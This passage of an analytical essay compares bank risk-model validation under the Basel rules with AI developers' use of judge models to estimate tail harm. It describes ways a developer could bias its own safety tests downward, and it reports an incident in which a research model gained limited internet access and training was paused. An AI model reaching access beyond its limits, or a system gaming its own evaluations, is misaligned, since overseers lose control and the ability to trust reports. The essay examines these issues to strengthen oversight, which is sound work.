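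| Halves every score | 1.00 | 0.49 | Red | 5.0 |
| Adds 0.2 to every score | 1.00 | 0.10 | Amber | 10.2 |
| Assigns the right set of scores to answers at random | about 0 | 0 | Red | 10.0 |
| Gives the five worst answers a 0 and scores the rest correctly | 0.88 | 0.02 | Green | 2.0 |

The first and third judges show why the test needs both metrics, since each of them passes one perfectly and fails the other. But the only judge in the green zone is the one that misses every dangerous answer. If a judge moves the worst fraction $p$ of answers to the bottom of its ranking and orders the others correctly, the rank correlation is about

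$$1-6p(1-p).$$

With 250 answers, a scoring model could miss the eight worst and still be rated green. Both metrics cover the whole distribution, so a handful of answers hardly affects either.

An auditor should therefore also compare the judge with human raters in the tail alone, using a measure such as the share of severely harmful answers that the judge also rates severe, or the difference between the CVaR from human ratings and the CVaR from the judge's ratings. Five severe answers are too few for a reliable result. To find more, the auditor can have people rate extra answers to provocative prompts and extra answers that at least one judge flagged, then reweight both groups to their normal frequency. The sample must also include answers that no judge flagged, or it will miss the errors that all the judges share.

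### Hedged desks and safe models

Banks and their consultants have objected to the attribution test for years, and one of their complaints also applies to judges. The original test used ratios based on the mean and variance of the profit or loss that the risk model failed to explain. KPMG (2018) reports that failure rates were very high and that hedged portfolios, in which some positions offset the losses on others, failed systematically. The Committee responded in March 2018 by proposing a test combining a rank correlation with a comparison of distributions. The problem persisted, however. The trade publication Risk.net reports in *Why FRTB model test loves volatility, but hates hedges* that desks pass more easily when price swings are large or their hedging is poor.

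The reason is that a hedged desk's results vary little from day to day, so even small errors in the risk model can change their ranking. The same problem affects judges. Suppose a judge's score is the human rating plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and both the ratings and the errors are normally distributed. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the rank correlation is about 0.94, which is in the green zone. If they have a standard deviation of 1, it falls to about 0.69, which is in the red zone, even though the judge's errors are the same size.

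As a model becomes safer, its answers vary less in harm, so the same judge's scores will tend to correlate less strongly with human ratings. A developer can exploit the opposite effect and raise the correlation by filling the test set with recipes and bomb-building instructions, which any judge can tell apart, and leaving out the borderline cases. An auditor should ask how widely the human ratings varied as well as how strongly they correlated with the judge's scores.

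Human ratings are also noisier than a trading desk's prices. If two separate panels rate the same answers and their averages correlate at 0.5, even a judge that reproduced the true consensus perfectly would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with either panel. No judge could reliably reach 0.80, so a developer should measure agreement between panels first and base the limits on that instead of adopting the Basel thresholds.

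### The 2026 proposals to relax the test

On 19 March 2026, US agencies proposed new capital rules that would weaken the attribution test. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* presents the proposal as a way to make requirements simpler and more sensitive to risk, and sets a comment deadline of 18 June 2026. According to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simpson Thacher, a poor result on the test would have no automatic consequences for the first three years. After that, red desks would lose the use of their models and amber desks would lose part of the capital saving. Desks that fail backtesting would lose the use of their models from the start.

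Horril, writing for a software supplier, adds in *The Basel endgame* that the proposal drops the rank correlation and keeps only the comparison of distributions. Simpson Thacher also describes passing the test only in terms of distributions. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority has extended the period in which it monitors the correlation test, according to Risk.net's *Profit & loss (P&L)* page.

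Banks had asked for relief from the US rules. The derivatives trade body ISDA, in remarks carried by Mondo Visione, argued that the rules were so complex that they could end the use of internal models, and proposed a less stringent attribution test. If a test rejects sound models, banks may stop developing models and fall back on a cruder formula.

Developers should be cautious about copying this change for judges. Without the rank correlation, the judge that assigns the right set of scores to answers at random would move from red to green. That judge would give the correct CVaR for the sample, but it would be useless for selecting answers, training a policy or finding the conversations that people need to review. Banks still have daily backtesting, and few developers have anything comparable for a judge.

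### Harms with too little data to validate a judge

Sometimes there are too few examples to validate a model. The price of a rarely traded bond, for example, may have so few real observations that the Basel rules classify it as a *non-modellable* risk factor. The bank must then leave it out of its expected shortfall model and hold capital against a stress scenario instead. The scenario must be at least as cautious as expected shortfall at 97.5% confidence over a period of stress, and must assume that the bank needs at least 20 days to exit the position. If the bank can't provide a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss.

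A developer could treat a kind of harm in the same way when there are too few expert-rated examples to test the judge, as may be the case for help with an unfamiliar biological technique. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 100 and every answer in the worst 1% scores 12, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is 12. A further 0.2% of answers concern the unfamiliar technique, and the judge gives them all a 0. A stress scenario might assume that the judge's misses are as frequent and as serious as in the worst comparable area where people have tested it. If no such area exists, the maximum possible loss means scoring all of those answers 100. They then fill a fifth of the tail, and CVaR rises to

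$$0.2\times100+0.8\times12=29.6.$$

At α = 0.002 the CVaR would be 100, regardless of the model's other answers. That is reasonable, because the developer has no evidence for a better figure at that level. The developer can then either pay experts to rate more examples or have the model decline such requests.

The method has two limits that affect banks less. The most a bank can lose on a bond it owns is the bond's value, but the harm from a dangerous answer may have no obvious maximum, in which case somebody has to choose one, such as the 100 used here. The developer also needs to know how common the requests are, which is impossible for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

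Banks may disregard an exception caused by a non-modellable risk only if the capital they hold for that risk exceeds the entire loss and the supervisor does not object. In the Committee's example, a desk with a VaR of €1 million loses €1.5 million and holds €0.8 million of capital for the non-modellable risk. The exception still counts because that capital covers the excess over VaR but not the entire loss. By the same standard, a developer could excuse a harmful incident as a known gap in its judge only if its published estimate had already allowed for harm that severe.

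## Setting consequences that do not invite gaming or amplify crises

A backtest or validation review changes behaviour only if its result has consequences. A bank with a poor result must hold more capital and faces closer supervision. Such consequences create two problems. A bank that supplies its own risk estimates has a reason to make them low, and a limit tied to measured risk can force many banks to sell at the same time.

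### What a bank gains from a low estimate

A bank's capital requirement is a multiple of the risk figure its own model produces, so an estimate that is 20% too low immediately cuts the requirement by 20%. Exceptions come later and raise the multiplier from 1.50 to at most 2.00.

That increase corrects for the low estimate but adds little penalty. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% threshold is about 1.13 times the 98% threshold, and the multiplier for five exceptions (1.70) is likewise 1.13 times the multiplier for none. The Basel Committee says the increases are generally meant to return a model to 99% coverage.

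The table shows what a bank would pay in the long run if it scaled down all its estimates. The calculation assumes that daily losses are independent and normally distributed, and that the supervisor never withdraws permission to use the model.

| Understatement | Exceptions expected in a year | Chance of green zone | Average multiplier | Capital, relative to an honest bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
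| None | 2.5 | 89% | 1.53 | 100% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 53% | 1.63 | 96% |
| 20% | 7.8 | 10% | 1.84 | 96% |
| 30% | 12.9 | 0.3% | 1.98 | 91% |

Every dishonest bank in the table pays less than the honest one, even after its exceptions have raised its multiplier. In the first year, before the multiplier rises, it saves the full 10%, 20% or 30%. The bank that understates its risk the most also saves the most, because the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions. The threat of losing permission to use its model deters it, along with the burden of answering supervisors' questions.

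### Evidence that banks understate risk

Outsiders cannot see whether a bank's low risk estimate is a mistake or deliberate. To help distinguish the two, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, examined when exceptions occur. If a bank's VaR is accurate, its exception rate does not depend on its riskiness or capital. If exceptions become more common after the bank's capital falls, its incentives are a likely reason.

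One study used VaR figures and exceptions for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. It compared each bank with itself over time, after removing effects common to all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%.

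The main rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis, so their models failed just as their capital fell. Begley and colleagues tested this at the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to end up in amber anyway, so it has less to lose from another. Such banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer, but a persistently bad model would also produce that gap. Low equity was associated with a larger rise in exceptions among the banks that expected to be in amber. This is stronger evidence, but only 24 of the 445 observations fell in that group and the result is of borderline significance (p = 0.06).

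The effect was also strongest when it did the most damage, in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed. In that quarter, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions.

Loans allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, which a group of banks funds jointly. Each bank reports its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default, so the estimates describe the same event at the same time. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. This held when Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as general optimism.

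An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covered 15 banks and found gaps of up to one percentage point between the estimates of banks with low and high capital. It estimated that such gaps could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, on which capital requirements depend, by 33%. The researchers' slides on the same work give a reduction of up to 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests these banks priced loans using information they left out of their reports.

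*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies a rule change that, from 2007, let large German banks move their loans, one portfolio at a time, to a system in which their own default estimates set the capital requirement. For a while, a company could therefore have one loan whose estimate affected capital and another, from a different bank, whose estimate did not. The 2021 working paper reports that for the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, the required capital would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

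The errors in banks' default estimates were largest for loans made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so an auditor who looked only for altered figures would have found nothing wrong. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

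Such a bias can enter through many of a bank's legitimate choices. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data history, and that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. Backtesting can be biased too. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many US and international banks included fees and commissions in the profits they used for backtesting. Steady fee income offsets trading losses, so a bad model can pass.

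### Banks that overstated their risk

Banks can also overestimate their risk. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks and estimated that they had overstated VaR by 19% to 79%. Over 7,354 trading days, the banks had two exceptions when 74 were expected. Pérignon and colleagues attribute this to extreme caution and to adding up the VaRs of different business lines without allowing enough for gains in one to offset losses in another.

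The two sets of findings can be reconciled because a bank's incentives depend on its capital. A bank with ample capital gives up little by reporting a high VaR, and it avoids awkward questions. A bank that is short of capital has more reason to cut its estimate. In Begley and colleagues' sample, banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. An accurate model would have produced 0.63. The 12-year average of 0.54 is close to that figure, although the average for each of the three periods is not.

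Canadian banks show part of this pattern. In *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions at the five largest banks during a period that included the crisis, against 43 expected. The banks' earlier margin of caution had disappeared. More volatile markets could explain this without any change in the banks' honesty.

### Output floors and the US proposal to drop some models

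Supervisors can limit how much a bank gains from a low risk estimate. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms introduced an *output floor*, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure given by the regulators' standard formulas. If the formulas give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use 72.5. Lowering the models' figure from 60 to 50 would not change the figure the bank must use.

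The floor also penalizes banks whose models are accurate. A bank whose true figure is 60 still has to use 72.5, so it has less reason to keep safe assets and can gain by moving into assets that are riskier than the formulas assume. The floor also doesn't weaken the incentive to understate between 72.5 and 100.

US agencies went further for some risks in their March 2026 proposal. Large US banks currently calculate capital with both standard formulas and their own models, and the stricter result applies. According to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), the proposal would replace this with one calculation that doesn't use banks' models for credit risk or operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and system failures). Banks could still use their own models for market risk. The proposal would sometimes cap the modelled requirement at the standard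 one, and Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that it rejects the output floor for market risk.

Trading models can be checked sooner than credit models because they make a forecast every day. That is one reason to treat trading differently, though the agencies may have had others. The median default probability in the German data was 0.38% a year, so a bank with 1,000 such borrowers would expect 3.8 defaults annually. If the bank understated the probability by a quarter, it would forecast 2.9. Four defaults would be unremarkable under either forecast, and a supervisor would need many years of data to tell the two apart.

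The agencies estimate that the proposal alone would raise the largest banks' core capital requirements by 1.4%, but that requirements would fall by 4.8% when it is combined with proposed changes to stress tests and to a surcharge on the very largest banks, according to Debevoise. The Federal Reserve approved the proposals by six votes to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

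### Developers that test their own models

An AI developer is in a similar position when its own tests determine whether it can release a model or must first add safeguards. A low estimate of harm saves the developer time and money. The developer also chooses the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, and any of these can change a tail estimate substantially.

A team can produce an estimate that is too low without falsifying anything. Suppose it tries five equally good judges, whose estimates each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 20%. If the team adopts the judge that gives the lowest figure, its estimate will be about 23% too low on average. That is close to the bias in the bank studies, and every member of the team could defend the choice of judge in good faith.

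None of this shows that AI developers do understate harm. The bank studies suggest ways to find out:

- Following Begley and colleagues, an auditor could check whether harm after release exceeds a developer's forecasts more often when the developer is short of money or behind a competitor.
- Following Plosser and Santos, several developers could test the same models, to see whether each finds less harm in its own model than the others do. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but two companies and one exercise are too few to measure a bias.
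- Following Behn and colleagues, an auditor could compare tests that decide a release with tests of the same behaviour that decide nothing.

A penalty can also offset the gain, provided that it is large enough for the chance of detection. Let $s$ be what a developer saves by understating harm, $F$ the penalty for a bad result after release, $q_1$ the chance of that result if the developer has understated harm and $q_0$ the chance if it has been honest. Honesty pays when

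$$(q_1-q_0)\,F > s.$$

In the earlier review of 500,000 conversations, a system twice as harmful as claimed landed in amber or red 67% of the time, and a system that exactly met its claim did so 7% of the time. At those rates, the penalty has to be at least 1.7 times the saving. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful conversations, those chances fall to 7% and 0.1%, and the penalty has to be about 15 times the saving. Better review is probably easier to arrange than a penalty that large, which a developer might be unable to pay.

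Heavy penalties can also backfire. If every finding can delay a release, a developer has a reason not to look very hard for problems. One response is to require a minimum amount of outside testing. Another is to penalize developers less for harm they reported in advance than for harm they failed to forecast.

The closest equivalent of an output floor is a default safeguard that applies unless the developer can show that it isn't needed. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Such a default limits how much a developer gains from a favourable test result, but it also causes unnecessary refusals if the model was safe without it.

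### How a risk limit can amplify a crisis

Even an honest risk estimate can worsen a crisis if a limit depends on it. For example, a trading desk may have a $10 million limit on its one-day 99% VaR and hold an asset whose daily price changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation (volatility) of 1%. VaR is then 2.33% of the position, so the desk can hold about $430 million. If measured volatility halves during a calm spell, the desk can hold about $860 million. If it does so and volatility then returns to 1%, its VaR doubles to $20 million and it has to sell about $430 million of the asset, probably in a falling market.

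The problem grows if many desks follow the same rule, because the sales that reduce each desk's own risk make the market more dangerous. They push the price down further, which raises measured volatility. If volatility reaches 1.25%, each desk's limit falls to about $344 million and the desk has to sell another $86 million.

Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues made this criticism in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), years before the financial crisis. They argued that bank rules treated risk as if it came from outside the financial system, when much of it comes from how banks react to one another. In their view, VaR-based rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen.

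*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) provides some evidence that large US financial institutions behave like the desk in the example. They borrowed more relative to their equity when VaR per dollar of assets was low, and less when it was high. But in the paper's theoretical model, the limit on borrowing comes from the firms' lenders, who will not fund a borrower whose risk of default rises. If that is right, the cycle would exist without any capital rule, and a better rule could only dampen it.

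The backtest adds to this effect. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, models fitted to a calm year produced clusters of exceptions at many banks. Under the normal rules, these would have raised the banks' multipliers just as their capital was under strain. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by holding less capital for risks outside their VaR models. The European Central Bank lowered another part of the multiplier, which supervisors set, and said it wanted banks to be able to keep making markets.

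That relief made sense at the time, because a sudden change in markets doesn't prove that a model was badly built. Penalties applied in a crisis also make the crisis worse. But waiving them weakens the deterrent, because banks that expect a waiver have an incentive to keep their estimates low beforehand. Begley and colleagues found the strongest signs of understatement in quarters when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when a bank can most reasonably expect a waiver.

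### Calibrating to the worst year

One way to weaken the cycle is to stop the requirement from following recent volatility. The Basel Committee's calibration to the worst 12 months since at least 2007 does this. Some of a bank's risk factors have no data that old, so the rule uses a reduced set that does and then scales up the result:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}}\times\max\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{full, current}}}{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, current}}},\,1\right).$$

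If the reduced set gives $40 million for the stress period, and the current figures are $12 million for the full set and $10 million for the reduced set, the result is $40 million × 12/10 = $48 million. If volatility then doubles for every risk factor, the current figures become $24 million and $20 million, but the result stays at $48 million because the doubling cancels out of the ratio. On average, the reduced set must also account for at least 75% of the full measure, so that a bank can't leave most of its risk out of the stress calculation.

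Applied to the trading desk, the same idea would mean always calculating risk with crisis-level volatility, say 2%. The desk could then hold $215 million at all times. Because it would not build up $860 million in calm months, it would not have to sell when volatility rose.

This stability reduces lending and trading in ordinary times, since the desk holds half of what a measured volatility of 1% would allow. The rule also relies on the next crisis resembling one since 2007. A portfolio of assets that did well in those years gets a low requirement, even if they have since become risky. If a worse crisis arrives, the bank has to update its stress period, and the requirement still jumps during the crisis. Stressed calibration also does not change the backtest, because the VaR for that test is based on recent data. If a bank moved from green to red, the multiplier on its $48 million would rise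 from 1.5 to 2, raising this part of the requirement from $72 million to $96 million.

A second remedy, the *countercyclical buffer*, is extra capital that regulators require banks to hold when credit is growing fast and release when trouble starts. It can reach 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, or more if a country chooses. The Bank of England cut Britain's from 1% to zero in March 2020. Many other countries had nothing to release because they had never raised theirs above zero. The main weakness of the idea is that someone has to recognise a boom and act against it while business is good. An automatic rule avoids that difficulty, but in models where banks decide how much risk to take, simple rules tied to the cycle can perform worse than a small buffer that never changes.

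### Do AI safeguards loosen in calm periods?

AI safeguards do not have a long record through calm and turbulent periods, so any parallel here is an inference from how the rules work. Three arrangements could produce something like procyclicality.

A limit set relative to the previous model can let harm build up over successive releases. If each new model may cause up to 10% more harm than the last, five releases can raise the rate by 61% and ten by 159%, with every release inside the limit. A fixed reference point prevents this drift, much as the year 2007 anchors the Basel calibration. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a partial safeguard against such drift. Under that policy, Anthropic decided whether a model needed a full assessment by comparing it with the last model to have had one, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger a new assessment.

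Limits relative to competitors have a similar effect, and developers have written them into their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar clause. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

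The argument for such clauses is that one developer's restraint achieves little if a worse system is already available. But the clauses could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, and OpenAI's conditions slow that process without stopping it. Bank regulators face the same pressure, and Mondaq warns that other countries may relax their rules in response to the US proposal.

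A developer could also ease its safeguards after a quiet period. These policies set requirements mainly by what a model can do, so easing after few incidents would be discretionary, not automatic. A quiet period is weak evidence of low risk, as banks' good results before the financial crisis showed. If reviewers find five harmful conversations a year on average, they will find none in 29% of quarters, and if the rate of harm doubles, they will still find none in 8%. The safeguards themselves may also be the reason there were few incidents.

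A stressed calibration would help here too. The developer could set its thresholds using traffic from the worst month of attacks it has seen, and leave them unchanged. In the earlier example of provocative prompts, that would mean calibrating for a 20% share all year, even when the actual share is 5%. Users with harmless requests would get more refusals as a result.

The third possibility is that several developers rely on the same classifier as a judge. If someone finds a wording that the classifier misses, all of their safeguards fail at once. The developers may then all tighten their safeguards together, and every service would refuse users with legitimate needs in the same week.

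OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a clear case of tightening controls after something has gone wrong. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI later described a second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Training resumed without live internet access, with continual tests of the containment and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

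The pause was temporary, like the increase in a multiplier after exceptions. The new controls are closer to a stressed calibration, because they apply whether or not the past few months have been quiet. The comparison with procyclical rules will fit only if OpenAI relaxes the controls because a long period has passed without incidents.

Banking crises become so severe because when one bank sells an asset, the price falls for every other bank that holds it, which raises their measured risk and forces them to sell as well. The parallel does not extend to this step, because no market price links AI developers in this way. OpenAI's pause did not make any other company's model more dangerous or push it over a limit.

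Users who move between services are a weaker link between developers. Suppose two developers of equal size each have 5% provocative prompts and, as in the earlier example, a CVaR of 0.2 against a limit of 0.25. One tightens its safeguards, and all of its provocative users switch to the other. Provocative prompts rise to 9.5% of the second developer's traffic, and its CVaR rises to 0.38. The second developer now has to tighten too, but this sends no new risk back to the first, whose safeguards are already strict. The users give up or go to a third service, and the chain ends when no service will answer them.
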